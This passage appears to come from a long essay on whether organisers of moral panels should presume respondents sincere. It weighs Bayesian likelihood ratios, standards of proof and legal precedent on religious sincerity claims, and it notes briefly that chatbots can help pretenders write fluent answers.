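Odds show how much more evidence the organiser needs. Before the test, the odds of insincerity are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the person is pretending than if they are sincere. A flag has a ratio of 80/20 = 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 19. To reach a probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, the evidence needs a combined ratio of 4 × 19 = 76.

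Three independent flags would multiply the odds by 64, giving a probability of 77 per cent, just short of the threshold. A fourth would raise it well above the threshold. But flags are rarely independent. If two interviewers both distrust a woman because she hesitates before speaking, they are reacting to the same behaviour, so the second opinion adds little to the first.

The necessary likelihood ratio depends on the share *q* of professed holders who are insincere. In general it is (*E*/*I*) × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

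| Insincere share of professed holders | Ratio needed if the mistakes are equally bad | Ratio needed if wrongful exclusion is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 76 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 |

These calculations depend on how likely insincerity is, but a presumption was supposed to work without that information. If an organiser could calculate *p* for every respondent, it wouldn't need a presumption. Organisers seldom know what share of their respondents are pretending or how often their tests err, and their guesses about an individual may reflect prejudice. The formula is more useful for setting the standard before anyone has answered, because the organiser can then argue about how harmful each kind of error would be without knowing whom the standard will benefit.

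A presumption can also protect people whom the formula would reject. If 85 per cent of those who professed some view were known to be pretending, the formula would exclude them all, including the sincere 15 per cent, without any evidence about them as individuals. A rule that required individual evidence would keep them all until such evidence appeared. This rule is less accurate, and it can be defended only on the ground that organisers owe people individual consideration. Godden and Walton suggest that the force of a presumption depends on the reasons behind it, and that rebutting one should normally take less than conclusive proof. A standard of 80 per cent, with a requirement of individual evidence, is consistent with their view.

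### The argument and what it needs

The case for presuming sincerity rests on four premises.

1. Sincerity tests make many mistakes.
2. They wrongly reject some kinds of honest people more often than others.
3. Excluding a sincere person is worse than including a pretender.
4. Few of the people who profess a view are pretending.

In the example of 1,000 respondents, pretenders are so few and the test is so weak that the conclusion holds even if wrongly excluding someone isn't the worse mistake. If including a pretender were four times as bad as excluding a sincere person, the threshold for exclusion would be 20 per cent, and a respondent with a single flag would still have only a 17 per cent chance of being a pretender. How bad each mistake is relative to the other matters more when pretenders are common or the evidence is better.

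### Trusting people by default

The premise that tests of sincerity are unreliable is the best supported, at least for judgments based on manner, where Bond and DePaulo found 54 per cent accuracy. But it doesn't establish that trust is the right default, because someone who can't tell honest people from liars might conclude that nobody's word is worth much.

Philosophers of testimony disagree about this default. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that people naturally tend both to speak the truth and to believe what others tell them. Children trust almost everyone, and experience later teaches them to be more selective. Tyler Burge argued in "Content Preservation" (1993) that a person is entitled to accept what someone presents as true, if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Elizabeth Fricker opposed such views in "Against Gullibility" (1994), arguing that a hearer has no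 general right to presume that a speaker is trustworthy and should assess the speaker for signs that they are not.

The organiser of a moral panel needs less trust in speakers than Burge defends. His principle entitles a hearer to believe what a speaker says about the world. An organiser who presumes that a sheep farmer is sincere only has to accept that the farmer thinks farming does animals no wrong, not that the farmer is right. Most people are also well placed to know their own moral views, so the organiser mainly has to worry about whether they are honest. A hearer who wants to know whether sheep feel grief must also worry about whether the speaker is competent to judge.

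Fricker's objection still has some force against a blanket presumption, because monitoring can include paying attention to what is at stake and what the person has said elsewhere. It would add little if it were limited to watching a stranger's face, since people do that so badly. An organiser who knows that a company has promised its staff a bonus for writing 0 has a reason to doubt their sincerity. Burge's principle allows for such reasons too, so the two positions recommend much the same treatment of a known bribe. They differ more over a respondent about whom the organiser knows nothing.

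For that respondent, counting the answer seems the better default. If the organiser required positive evidence before trusting anyone, it would have hardly any answers to combine, and those would come disproportionately from people with records to show. This practical argument doesn't settle whether Burge or Fricker is right about when belief is justified.

### Unequal mistakes and credibility

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker says that a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when hearers believe them less than they should. When prejudice about the speaker's social identity causes the deficit, she calls it testimonial injustice, which wrongs the speaker as someone capable of knowing things and passing them on. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who tells the truth to a white jury that will not believe him.

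The honest autistic speakers in Lim and colleagues' experiment also suffered a credibility deficit, but probably not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because viewers doubted them before anyone mentioned autism. Still, an innocent misreading that takes away someone's say in a public decision harms them as much as a bigoted one would, so the case for presuming sincerity doesn't require the mistakes to be anyone's fault.

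Fricker proposes that hearers become aware of their prejudices and correct for them. That is difficult when even researchers can't identify which behaviour viewers are reacting to. A presumption requires less self-knowledge because it limits the effect of the interviewer's suspicion.

A presumption of sincerity reduces wrongful exclusions but doesn't spread the remaining ones equally between groups. Suppose honest people's suspicion scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups, and one group scores half a standard deviation higher on average. A cut-off one standard deviation above the lower group's average wrongly rejects 16 per cent of that group and 31 per cent of the higher one. Raising the cut-off by another standard deviation reduces these figures to about 2 and 7 per cent. Far fewer people lose their say, and the gap falls from 15 percentage points to 4, but the higher-scoring group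 goes from being twice as likely to be wrongly excluded to three times as likely.

In *Ballard*, Jackson doubted that courts could separate what a person believes from what seems believable, and he expected non-believers to distrust experiences they had never had. The legal scholar Kathleen Brady wants courts to require clear and unmistakable evidence before finding a religious claimant insincere. She argues that a demanding standard makes judges less likely to mistake a strange belief for a dishonest claim.

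Chapman accepts the worry but thinks the remedy would also make false claims harder to remove, so he rejects it. He would keep the ordinary standard and forbid courts to infer insincerity from implausibility. He notes that most people know someone whose sincere beliefs they find implausible, and he thinks it should be enough to instruct jurors to set aside their bias against implausible beliefs.

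Yet in the same article Chapman observes that people find it hard to ignore relevant evidence even when the rules tell them to. If so, an interviewer who finds equal concern for insects absurd may sincerely try to obey the instruction and still be influenced by that reaction. A higher standard of proof gives some protection against the bias that remains, so an organiser worried about unusual views has reason to adopt both the instruction and the higher standard.

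### Is wrongful exclusion worse?

The animal panel gives little support to the idea that wrongly excluding an honest member distorts the result more than wrongly including a pretender. The ninety honest members have an average of 0.4. From that baseline, adding a pretender who writes 0 lowers the average by 0.0044. Excluding an honest member who wrote 0.8 instead lowers it by 0.0045, and excluding one who wrote 0.3 raises it by only 0.0011.

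If accuracy were all that mattered, the two mistakes would be about equally bad for the member with the unusual view, and the threshold would be 50 per cent. For the member with the common view, wrongful exclusion would be only a quarter as bad as wrongful inclusion, and the threshold would be 20 per cent. The pretenders' answers also all shift the result in the same direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of random exclusions partly cancel out. A ratio of four to one against exclusion therefore needs a justification other than accuracy.

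That justification has to come from what organisers owe respondents. When the company excludes a sincere person, that person loses their whole say, and the company has in effect called them a liar. When it admits one pretender, each of the ninety honest members' shares falls from 1/90 to 1/91, or by about 1 per cent. These losses add up to roughly one person's share, so anyone who simply sums them will find little difference between the two mistakes. Wrongful exclusion looks worse to those who think a large loss to one person matters more than many small losses of the same total size.

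This reply depends on the dilution staying small. Ten pretenders reduce each honest member's share by a tenth. If 900 false respondents joined the same ninety honest members through an open web form, each member would lose 91 per cent of their share, which is close to exclusion. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), a case about unequal electoral districts, the US Supreme Court said that diluting a citizen's vote can deny the right to vote as effectively as barring the citizen from voting. The ratio of *E* to *I* should therefore fall as the number of suspected pretenders grows.

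The standard of proof for excluding a respondent also depends on why respondents have a say. People whom the decision affects are owed a say, but people consulted only as evidence have no right to be included. For the part of the question that concerns the hens, an organiser might therefore reasonably treat excluding a sincere person and including a pretender as equally bad, and require only a 50 per cent probability of pretence. Even then, the doubter bears the burden of persuasion, and the worked example still requires evidence 19 times likelier from a pretender than from a sincere person.

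### Rewards and rare views

The assumption that pretenders are few fails most easily, because rewards attract them. Moustafa mentions a Virginia prison where about half the inmates signed up for Ramadan in 2009 and staff later concluded that many of them were not practising Muslims. With the same test as before, a flagged person is 63 per cent likely to be insincere if 30 per cent of professed holders are pretending, and 80 per cent likely if half are.

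Moustafa replies that religious accommodations are less attractive than officials imagine. Kosher meals in Michigan's prisons arrive frozen from separate kitchens, and it is hard to keep living by strict religious rules just to get a benefit. The reply works less well for a survey, because writing 0 on a form takes no effort and commits the respondent to nothing. But most respondents have little to gain personally from shifting an average, so the danger of insincere answers is greatest when an organised interest can recruit many respondents.

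The number of pretenders may also depend on the rule. An organiser might find that 5 per cent of respondents lied under a strict rule, set its standard accordingly and announce that it will presume everyone sincere. Some people who had thought lying too risky may then try it. The estimate would then be out of date, and the organiser would need a new one to know whether its standard still made sense.

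Rare views are a harder case, because a presumption is supposed to protect the people who hold them. In the earlier example of a view with 100 sincere holders and 99 pretenders, a flag would raise the probability that someone is pretending to just under 80 per cent, so the flag alone would almost be enough to exclude them.

But if the test is biased against unusual opinions and flags half of the sincere holders, the probability is only 61 per cent. Organisers who used the test's general error rates would believe they had nearly met their standard of proof when they were well short of it. So for rare views, the case for a presumption depends more on the test being biased than on pretenders being few, and organisers would have to check for that bias view by view.

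### The costs of letting pretenders in

Chapman's case against special protection for claimants begins with the people harmed by a false claim. When an army excuses a conscientious objector, it calls up someone else. Respecting a sincere objector's conscience requires this, but if the objector was lying, another man goes to war in his place and nobody's conscience is any freer. A false answer on the animal panel likewise harms honest members and perhaps hens, and *I* should include all of these harms.

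He also describes "suspicion creep", in which judges who feel unable to question a claimant's sincerity may let their doubts affect another part of the decision. One American prisoner, who professed to worship the Flying Spaghetti Monster, asked to eat large bowls of pasta and wear pirate clothing. A judge who suspected he was joking but felt unable to question his sincerity might rule that the belief was not a religion, or that the prison's rules did not really burden it. Later claimants with sincere but unfamiliar beliefs would then face a narrower definition of religion or burden.

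The same could happen on a panel. Staff who disbelieve a respondent but are not allowed to say so could classify the answer as off topic or decide that it failed a technical check. This is a good argument against automatic acceptance, but a weaker one against a rebuttable presumption, because staff with a real reason for doubt can state it and let the respondent answer. The problem would return if the standard of proof were impossible to meet, and an 80 per cent standard may seem impossible to staff whose only evidence is a hunch.

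False claims can also harm sincere people by discrediting the legal protection they rely on. The comedian John Oliver founded a mock church in 2015 to show how easily American preachers obtain tax exemptions, and Chapman fears that people who think the law protects frauds will stop supporting religious liberty. He also describes a man charged with illegally importing leopard skins who said he needed them for his Santeria faith. The court rejected this defence, partly because excusing him would encourage others to invent the same belief. Chapman thinks a speculative risk that others will lie shouldn't defeat a sincere claim. A public body that expected many false answers might even stop asking the public at all.

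## What should count as strong evidence of insincerity

A presumption of sincerity protects respondents only if the organiser also limits what evidence can rebut it. If interviewers may treat a hesitant voice or a strange opinion as strong evidence of insincerity, they will exclude many honest people even under a demanding standard of proof. Courts that hear claims of religious belief have faced this problem for decades.

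### The European rule and its exception

Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Wolff (2021), in *True believers?*, quotes guidance from the European Court of Human Rights that national authorities should not doubt a person's sincerity without "solid, cogent evidence". The burden of proof is therefore on the authority. In several cases the Court has found a government's evidence irrelevant or too weak even though the claimant offered nothing in reply. The "solid, cogent evidence" standard doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so how useful it is depends on which facts count as solid.

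The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the Convention* lists moral views such as veganism, pacifism and opposition to abortion among the sincerely held convictions that Article 9 protects. To qualify, a conviction must reach a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance, and the state may not then assess its legitimacy. A British man who took long naked walks because he believed the human body was inoffensive failed to meet this requirement. A moral panel shouldn't copy the requirement, because most people who give a hen's suffering a weight of 0.3 probably couldn't present a more developed philosophy than his.

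The Court made an exception in *Case of Kosteski v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2006). Muslims in that country had a right to paid leave on Islamic holidays. Kosteski stayed away from work on one, was fined, and said he was a Muslim, but largely refused to support the claim. The Court saw nothing oppressive in asking for "some level of substantiation" when an employee wants a privilege that most people don't have. It takes the same approach to conscientious objectors. Wolff explains that these exemptions greatly benefit the person who gets them and burden other people. He finds it harder to understand why the Court took a Latvian prisoner's account of his Hindu faith almost at face value, since the privileges the prisoner wanted also burdened others.

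The answers of all 100 members of the animal panel count equally, so an ordinary place on it is not an uncommon privilege. The exception would apply to a member who asked for more. If a woman wanted her answer to count three times because her convictions were unusually deep, the company could fairly ask her to show that they were.

### Judging sincerity without judging truth

Under *Ballard*, American courts may not judge whether a religious belief is true, but they may ask whether a claimant holds it. The trial judge in that fraud case told the jury not to speculate about whether the events the defendants described had happened, and to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed in them. Mohammadi points out in *Sincerity, Religious Questions, and the Accommodation Claims of Muslim Prisoners* that the Supreme Court never used the word "sincerity" in the case, but lawyers have treated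 it as the source of the sincerity test ever since.

The Supreme Court hasn't fully explained why courts may not decide whether a religious belief is true. Mohammadi thinks the best basis is probably the constitutional ban on establishing a religion, since a judge who rules that a doctrine is false takes an official side in a religious dispute. Courts can still decide whether someone holds a belief, in much the same way that they regularly decide whether someone acted intentionally.

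A moral panel has a similar reason to keep the two questions apart. The company convened the panel because it didn't want to decide alone how much a hen's suffering counts. If the company removes answers it considers false, the result will mostly reflect its own opinion, and the remaining members will give that opinion undeserved authority.

Jackson also objected in his dissent that belief comes in degrees, and he didn't know how much doubt made a believer a fraud. This difficulty affects nearly all panel members, since few can be certain what a hen's suffering is worth. But people count as insincere only if an ulterior motive is their whole reason for an answer, so a woman who writes 0.8 because she leans towards it, despite many misgivings, is sincere.

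### Strange views and solitary ones

Wolff considers five possible signs of insincerity. He rejects implausibility and disagreement with fellow believers, and accepts obvious unseriousness, ignorance of the professed belief and personal inconsistency. These matter mainly when the claimant has a likely ulterior motive. In *Skugar v. Russia*, members of the Russian Orthodox Church wanted the state to cancel their taxpayer numbers, which they regarded as a mark of the Antichrist. An exemption would have brought them only extra paperwork, so there was little reason to suspect them of pretending.

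Wolff uses "implausibility" to mean a weak connection between a belief and the practice it supposedly requires. He thinks a court can reject a Catholic's claim that his faith obliges him to do ten cartwheels every two hours at the office. But it shouldn't infer that the man is lying, because he may honestly disagree with the court about Catholicism. Nor does a court need that inference to reject a claim. In *D v. France*, a Jewish man refused to give his former wife the letter she needed for an Orthodox religious divorce. His claim failed because the refusal was not an expression of his religion, so nobody had to decide whether he was sincere.

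Only the first of these reasons applies to a panel. A court can dismiss a far-fetched claim without mentioning sincerity. But a respondent who writes 0.9 because she thinks hens remember past lives has answered the question, and an organiser who finds her reason absurd can discard her answer only by calling her insincere. The organiser is therefore more tempted to do so than a court would be, and has more need of a rule against it.

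Disagreement with fellow believers is disputed as evidence of insincerity. Chapman would let a court consider how well a claimant's beliefs fit those of their religious community, but not find the claimant insincere on that evidence alone, because this would favour mainstream beliefs. If the claimant also had an ulterior motive or had made contradictory statements, a unique belief could add to the case against them. He argues that ignoring it would let some pretenders succeed and require judges to disregard plainly relevant evidence.

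He is cautious about how far this goes, and cites a Supreme Court case about a Jehovah's Witness who resigned from a steel company because he would not build tank turrets. Indiana's highest court denied him unemployment benefits, partly because another Witness had no scruples about the work. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that such differences are common among people of the same faith.

Wolff thinks community fit has no clear bearing on sincerity. Eccentrics can be as sincere as conformists, and someone pretending to believe can copy what real believers do. He imagines a Muslim woman who believes that even a burqa reveals too much of her shape, and that her religion requires her to wear a cardboard box in public. No other Muslim would agree with her, but that is no reason to think she is lying. In *Skugar*, the Church's governing body had taken a different view of taxpayer numbers from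 the applicants, but the Strasbourg court still found no sign of insincerity.

For a panel, Wolff's position seems better, even in the combined cases Chapman has in mind. Suppose a salesman for a cage manufacturer is alone in claiming to believe that hens flourish only in confinement. His view is suspicious because it suits his employer so well, and it would be just as suspicious if ten colleagues claimed to share it. The organiser can therefore take account of his motive without also counting it against him that nobody else holds the view.

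The earlier arithmetic about rare views supports Chapman only if enough people pretend to hold them. It assumed that 1 per cent of everyone else was pretending, which is enough for pretenders to outnumber the sincere holders of a very rare view. That share might be realistic for a view that benefits an industry. For a view that nobody gains by professing, it could be close to zero, and then nearly everyone who professes the view is sincere, however few they are. The organiser should therefore ask who would want to fake a view before drawing any conclusion from its rarity.

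Many panel members have no community to be compared with. The company could look up what vegan societies think about eggs, but no society represents people who think a hen's suffering counts for 0.3.

### Jokes and ignorance

Parody religions are the main example of obvious unseriousness. The scripture of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster mentions a beer volcano, and a Dutch appeal court held that the church was not a belief system in the legal sense because it was not serious. Wolff specifies that the joking counts against the church, not the implausibility of its claims. Many religions that nobody doubts are serious also contain claims that outsiders find hard to believe.

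Even here a judge can be wrong about the individual. The American prisoner who wanted pirate clothing lost his case because the court found that his professed faith was not a religion. The court assumed for the sake of argument that he was sincere. He had several tattoos proclaiming the faith, and Chapman thinks it quite possible that he believed some of its doctrines.

On the animal panel, a man who demands equal weight for houseplants and gives his occupation as "fern" is probably joking, while one who makes the same demand and then explains for ten minutes how plants respond to damage probably isn't. The organiser can tell them apart from the rest of the form, without having any opinion about plants. But this kind of evidence only identifies people who want others to notice the joke. The poultry employees have every reason to avoid attention, and a plain answer of 0 is not evidence that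 they are insincere.

The case against Kosteski rested partly on a finding by Macedonia's Constitutional Court that he didn't know the basic tenets of Islam or how a person becomes a Muslim. Wolff accepts such evidence but warns that many devout people know little doctrine. They may practise their religion mainly through ritual and family life, and a sincere Christian may be unable to list the Ten Commandments.

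Members of a moral panel usually don't need any particular knowledge to answer sincerely, so ignorance is weak evidence of insincerity. A woman can sincerely answer 0.8 because she thought the hens she once kept were frightened of her, even if she has never heard of any philosopher. Her ignorance would mean more if she called herself a Jain but could not name one Jain belief. A more common problem is probably that a member misreads the scale and thinks 1 means "not at all". That answer doesn't report what the member thinks, but the remedy is to explain the question and let them answer again.

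### Conduct that seems to contradict the view

Writers on the subject rely most on personal inconsistency as evidence of insincerity, and Kosteski's case shows how strong such evidence can be. He asked for leave on Islamic holidays while celebrating Christian ones. He had not identified himself as a Muslim on his employment and insurance papers, and his diet and way of life suggested Christianity. He had no reasonable explanation for any of this.

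Apparent inconsistency between conduct and belief is often weak evidence of insincerity. Wolff calls some of it pseudo-inconsistency, because the conduct doesn't conflict with the belief. He discusses an American who claimed exemption from military service as a Jehovah's Witness and failed partly because he had repeatedly beaten his wife. The violence was reprehensible, but the Witnesses' objection to war typically rests on a biblical verse about nations taking up the sword, and domestic violence doesn't show that a man rejects that verse. The conduct has to concern roughly the same matter as the belief. It also has to conflict with the person's own version of the belief, which may be less strict than other people's. In *S.A.S. v. France*, the applicant wore a full-face veil on some occasions and not others, depending partly on her spiritual feelings. Wolff compares her to a Christian who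 doesn't mind working on most Sundays but does mind working on Easter Sunday.

Other conduct does conflict with the belief but has an acceptable explanation. One is social pressure. A civil servant who didn't want to help a gay couple adopt first gave a neutral reason, and mentioned his religion only after that had failed because, he said, he had been afraid of how people would react. Another is conversion, since someone who becomes Jewish this year may well have eaten pork last year. The third is moral failing, since people don't always live up to their beliefs. A convert who eats pork after converting may be backsliding, so Wolff wants either a pattern of such lapses or some further suspicious fact.

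Contradictory statements raise the same issues as contradictory conduct. Witmer, who lost his claim for exemption from military service in 1955, had first asked to stay on his father's farm and promised to produce food for the war effort. He later objected even to non-combatant service, arguing that a boy who makes snowballs is as responsible as the one who throws them. Chapman thinks the authorities were justified in disbelieving Witmer but would also have been justified in believing him. His test is whether the claim makes sense as part of the person's religious biography, including its changes and failures.

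### How courts have read Muslim prisoners' conduct

Judges may know these qualifications and still not follow them. Mohammadi examined dozens of federal cases about Muslim prisoners and found that judges frequently consulted Islamic doctrine, although the rule from *Ballard* forbids it. They relied on religious experts, looked for support in Islamic texts or among other Muslims, asked whether the prisoner generally behaved like a practising Muslim, and cited earlier decisions about other Muslim prisoners as if those settled what the prisoner before them believed. The cases are examples, so they can't show how often this happens. Not every judge named sincerity as the ground for the decision, but most of the claims failed at the first stage.

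Expert evidence about religious doctrine helped the prisoner in *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed a Muslim man to grow a half-inch beard. Of the seventeen outside briefs it received, the Court cited only one, by scholars of Islamic law, to support its point that his belief was not idiosyncratic. It added that a belief doesn't need to be shared. Lower courts more often used experts against prisoners. One man who wanted to begin his Ramadan fast several weeks before the usual date lost partly because he had given no evidence for his view of the calendar.

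The decisions about conduct are the most troubling for a panel that wants to use such evidence. A prisoner who was fasting for Ramadan lost his special meals after he ate one daytime meal during a short stay in the infirmary. He said that his religion allowed this, and Islamic law does have a doctrine of medical necessity, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision. Another court approved a policy of giving prayer rugs only to Muslims who had also signed up for a pork-free diet, on the theory that this would screen out insincere requests. Mohammadi argues that these courts compared prisoners with an imagined typical Muslim when they should have compared each prisoner with what he himself claimed to believe.

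An organiser could easily do the same with an imagined animal lover. Someone who writes 0.8 might go fishing, wear leather and dislike dogs, but none of that conflicts with a high number unless the person has also said these things are wrong.

Mohammadi proposes that courts admit they are testing plausibility, not that they follow the rule more strictly. They are asking whether a follower of the prisoner's religion could plausibly need what the prisoner asks for. Courts would be more candid, and this test would be easier to apply than one of private belief. But Mohammadi also recognises that looking to established traditions burdens people with less familiar religions or unorthodox interpretations. That burden seems a decisive objection for a panel that adopted a presumption partly to protect unusual views.

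A panel also has to decide whether to look for evidence of conduct. It normally has no record of how its members behave, so somebody would have to search their social media or ask what they eat. Suppose 60 per cent of people have done something that seems to contradict their stated values, and the company investigates only the 18 honest members with unusual views. It will find apparent inconsistencies in about 11 of them and none in the other 72 honest members, whom it didn't investigate. To treat members fairly, it would have to investigate everyone or nobody, and investigating everyone would be so intrusive that many people would decline to take part.

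What people say about their own answers is much better evidence. Chapman calls a recording of a claimant planning to invent a belief "pure gold". Sincere people hardly ever say they are faking their views, so one authentic message of this kind could be enough to pass the 80 per cent threshold, while a shopping receipt could not.

### Open questions and fluent answers

If someone raises a real doubt, the organiser needs a fair way to ask about it. Wolff draws on guidelines from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, for officials deciding whether an asylum seeker really belongs to a persecuted religion. The agency warns that quizzes on doctrine work badly. Knowledge varies with education, class and sex, and a correct answer in one region or sect may be wrong in another. Someone who plans to deceive can also memorise the answers. Officials should instead ask open questions about what the religion means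 to the person, what they do as part of it and, if they converted, why they did and how it has changed their life.

The Romanian government doubted that a prisoner called Vartic was a Buddhist, partly because he might have wanted better food. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his coherent account of how he practised his faith as evidence that he was sincere.

The method works well for a moral panel because it doesn't require a creed. An interviewer can ask what the member was thinking of when choosing the number, whether any case made the choice hard, and whether the member has ever disagreed with a friend about it. But the method depends on personal answers being hard to prepare, and a language model can now write a convincing story about a childhood visit to a battery farm in a few seconds. Westwood's survey-answering agent shows how little effort it takes to get coherent answers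 past an online check.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of sincere people and 40 per cent of pretenders could once give a coherent written account of their view. Pretenders were then six times as likely as sincere people to fail (60 per cent against 10). If chatbots now help 95 per cent of pretenders succeed, while sincere people answer as before, pretenders are only half as likely to fail, and failure becomes weak evidence of sincerity. An organiser who kept using the old rule would mostly remove people who wrote their own answers.

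Fluent writing is almost no evidence of sincerity when respondents can answer unsupervised, because a chatbot could have written it. It isn't evidence of insincerity either, since people also use chatbots to express views they hold. A live conversation still provides some evidence, because a pretender can rehearse with a chatbot beforehand but has to answer unexpected follow-up questions alone, and may contradict an earlier answer. Interviewers should listen for such contradictions and disregard how smoothly the person speaks, because people are poor at judging honesty from manner.

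A presumption of sincerity limits the damage, because ordinary respondents never had to prove their sincerity by being eloquent. The damage is greater where the claimant bears the burden of proof, as Kosteski did. Courts in those cases can give more weight to what a person has sacrificed. Wolff's examples are someone who loses a job rather than shave a beard and an objector who offers to do alternative community service. Members of a moral panel have rarely given up anything for their answers, and people with the least to spare would find it hardest to make a sacrifice.

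### Three difficult respondents

Suppose a woman thinks that an insect's suffering matters as much as a mammal's, knows nobody who agrees with her, and eats beef. The strangeness of her view and her isolation shouldn't count as evidence that she is insincere. Eating beef is inconsistent with her view, because if insects matter as much as cows then cows matter too, but people often fail to live up to moral views they sincerely hold. If 70 per cent of people who sincerely hold views like hers eat meat, and 95 per cent of pretenders do, her diet is only 1.36 times likelier if she is pretending. That would raise the probability that she is pretending from, say, 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. She also has nothing obvious to gain from pretending, so the organiser should count her answer without an interview.

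A fluent paid advocate is harder to judge, because he does well on all five kinds of evidence. He is serious and knowledgeable, his colleagues agree with him, and his public record is perfectly consistent because he is paid to keep it so. The money counts against him, but how much depends on what it pays for.

Suppose a poultry firm offers its staff a bonus for writing 0. If one in ten would have written 0 anyway and half of the others take the money, then of every 100 employees, 10 write 0 sincerely and 45 write it for the bonus. A 0 from that firm's staff is therefore about 82 per cent likely to be insincere. A salary is weaker evidence, because people tend to apply for advocacy jobs whose message they already accept. If 80 per cent of an association's advocates believe what they say, there is only a 20 per cent chance that a given advocate is pretending. The organiser would need further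 evidence, such as a private message in which he mocks the position, or a history of changing his views whenever he changed clients.

If the company still does not want professional advocates on the panel, it can exclude anyone paid to influence the result, whichever side pays them, and invite them to give evidence as witnesses instead. This conflict-of-interest rule would also exclude sincere advocates, so the company should announce it before recruiting anyone and should not describe it as a finding about anyone's honesty.

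The last case is a man who gave farmed animals almost no weight until last week and now writes 0.9. The organiser can't tell whether he means it now from what he ate or said before he changed his mind, but the timing might help. Wolff thinks an asylum seeker who converts to a persecuted religion shortly before applying deserves more scrutiny than one who has suffered for it for years, because the conversion coincided with a reason to fake it. So the organiser should find out what else happened last week. If a campaign group started paying for high answers, the organiser should ask him a few open questions. If he visited a broiler shed or listened to the panel's own expert witnesses, he has done what citizens' assemblies hope their members will do.

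The convert may change his mind again, as many people with no reason to lie do when they answer a moral question twice. A company that wants settled views could ask all 100 members the question again a month later and use the second answers. That would treat him like everyone else, and nobody would have to decide whether his conversion was real.

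## What happened where sincerity was presumed

Several public bodies that accept statements of conscience with little checking have left long records. The records show how many people made such statements and how many the authorities rejected, but not who was pretending, because nobody established that for any large group. They are therefore better evidence about the people a lenient rule still excludes than about the pretenders it lets in.

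### Religious exemptions in American appeals courts

Two federal statutes, passed in 1993 and 2000, let Americans seek exemptions from government rules that burden their religion. The claimant must first show that the belief is sincere and that the rule substantially burdens it. The government must then prove that it has a compelling reason for the rule and no less restrictive way of achieving its aim.

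In *Religion as Disobedience*, Wang (2023) collected the 291 cases from 1994 to June 2022 in which a federal appeals court reached a conclusion about sincerity under these statutes. The courts found the claimant sincere in 270 of them (93 per cent). In four of the twelve regional circuits, no claimant had ever failed on this ground. The Supreme Court hadn't found anyone insincere under either statute.

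The claimant formally bears the burden of proving sincerity, but in practice the courts apply something close to a presumption, because the government seldom contests it. The most common remarks in the opinions were that the state had not disputed the claimant's sincerity or that the court did not doubt it. The 93 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often judges believe claimants whose honesty is challenged.

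Wang concludes that the sincerity requirement is empty, and compares it with the first hurdle in other kinds of lawsuit. Plaintiffs clear that hurdle about 60 per cent of the time in disability cases, 27 per cent in employment discrimination cases and at most 16 per cent in antitrust cases. Wang concedes that the comparisons are imperfect and that the figures come mostly from trial courts. Similar success rates would be surprising anyway, because an antitrust plaintiff has to show harm to competition, while a religious claimant only has to show that they mean what they say.

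The better argument for Wang's conclusion is that government lawyers have few useful questions left to ask about sincerity. Under Supreme Court precedent, a belief doesn't have to be consistent, and the practice doesn't have to be central to the religion. The statutes add that the religion doesn't have to require the practice. Wang thinks this is why governments concede sincerity.

*Ramirez v. Collier* (2022) is Wang's main example of how lenient the courts have become. A Texas prisoner asked for his pastor to lay hands on him during his execution, although he had said in an earlier complaint that the pastor need not touch him. Suing again would also delay his death. Eight justices accepted his explanation that the earlier complaint was inaccurate and found ample evidence that he was sincere. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, describing the request as the latest step in 18 years of evasion.

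The contradiction was real evidence against Ramirez, but his motive to delay the execution was weaker evidence than it looks, since nearly every condemned prisoner would welcome a delay, including those who sincerely want their pastor's touch. A court could reasonably have decided the case either way, so the case is a poor illustration of a test that no longer works.

Governments have also won when they took the question of sincerity to a jury. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a church wanted to run a daycare centre in a residential area, and the jury found that it had not proved this was a sincere exercise of religion. Wang cites another jury verdict of insincerity that survived an appeal. Calling the sincerity test "empty" is therefore too strong, though the government evidently uses it very little.

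### The claimants who still failed

Supporters of broad exemptions could reply that the test is meant to have a low bar, so that it protects religious liberty as far as possible and removes only the most frivolous claims. They could also point out that 21 claimants did fail it. Wang anticipates this reply and answers it by examining who those claimants were.

| Claimants | Found insincere | All cases | Share |
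|---|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | 5 | 207 | 2.4% |
| Without a lawyer | 16 | 84 | 19.0% |
| Christian | 5 | 84 | 6.0% |
| All other faiths | 16 | 207 | 7.7% |

(The matching totals are a coincidence. The table divides the same 291 cases in two different ways.)

Claimants without a lawyer failed about eight times as often as those with one. The courts seldom examined a detailed record before rejecting them. Typically, the court said in a short unpublished decision that the claimant's allegations were conclusory or left out something the law required. A prisoner writing his own complaint may not know, as a lawyer would, which statements it has to contain. The mistake can also keep him from bringing later cases, because after three dismissals for defects of this kind, an American prisoner generally has to pay the full filing fee in advance to sue again.

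Some of the gap may arise because lawyers choose their clients and may turn away people whose stories they don't believe. The counts can't be used to separate this effect from the effect of poor drafting, or to determine how often the courts were right. Wang's figures would be the same if all 21 rejected claimants were honest people who wrote bad complaints and 50 of the 270 successful ones were pretending.

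Even so, the reasons the courts gave suggest that many of these claimants failed because of their paperwork. A lenient rule such as a presumption of sincerity can keep wrongful exclusions rare and still concentrate them on people who don't know what to write, much as the higher cut-off did in the earlier bell-curve example. The animal panel could avoid most of this by telling members what is missing from an answer and letting them add it.

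The difference between Christians and everyone else was not statistically significant. Wang suggests that judges may even be stricter about familiar religions, because they think they know what a sincere follower would do. But 21 adverse findings are too few to rule out a bias. With a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, the rate of adverse findings for other faiths could be anywhere from 8 percentage points higher than for Christians to 4.5 points lower.

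Courts can also reject unfamiliar beliefs without calling anyone insincere, as some did in the Muslim prisoners' cases that Mohammadi examined. A count of sincerity findings would miss these rejections.

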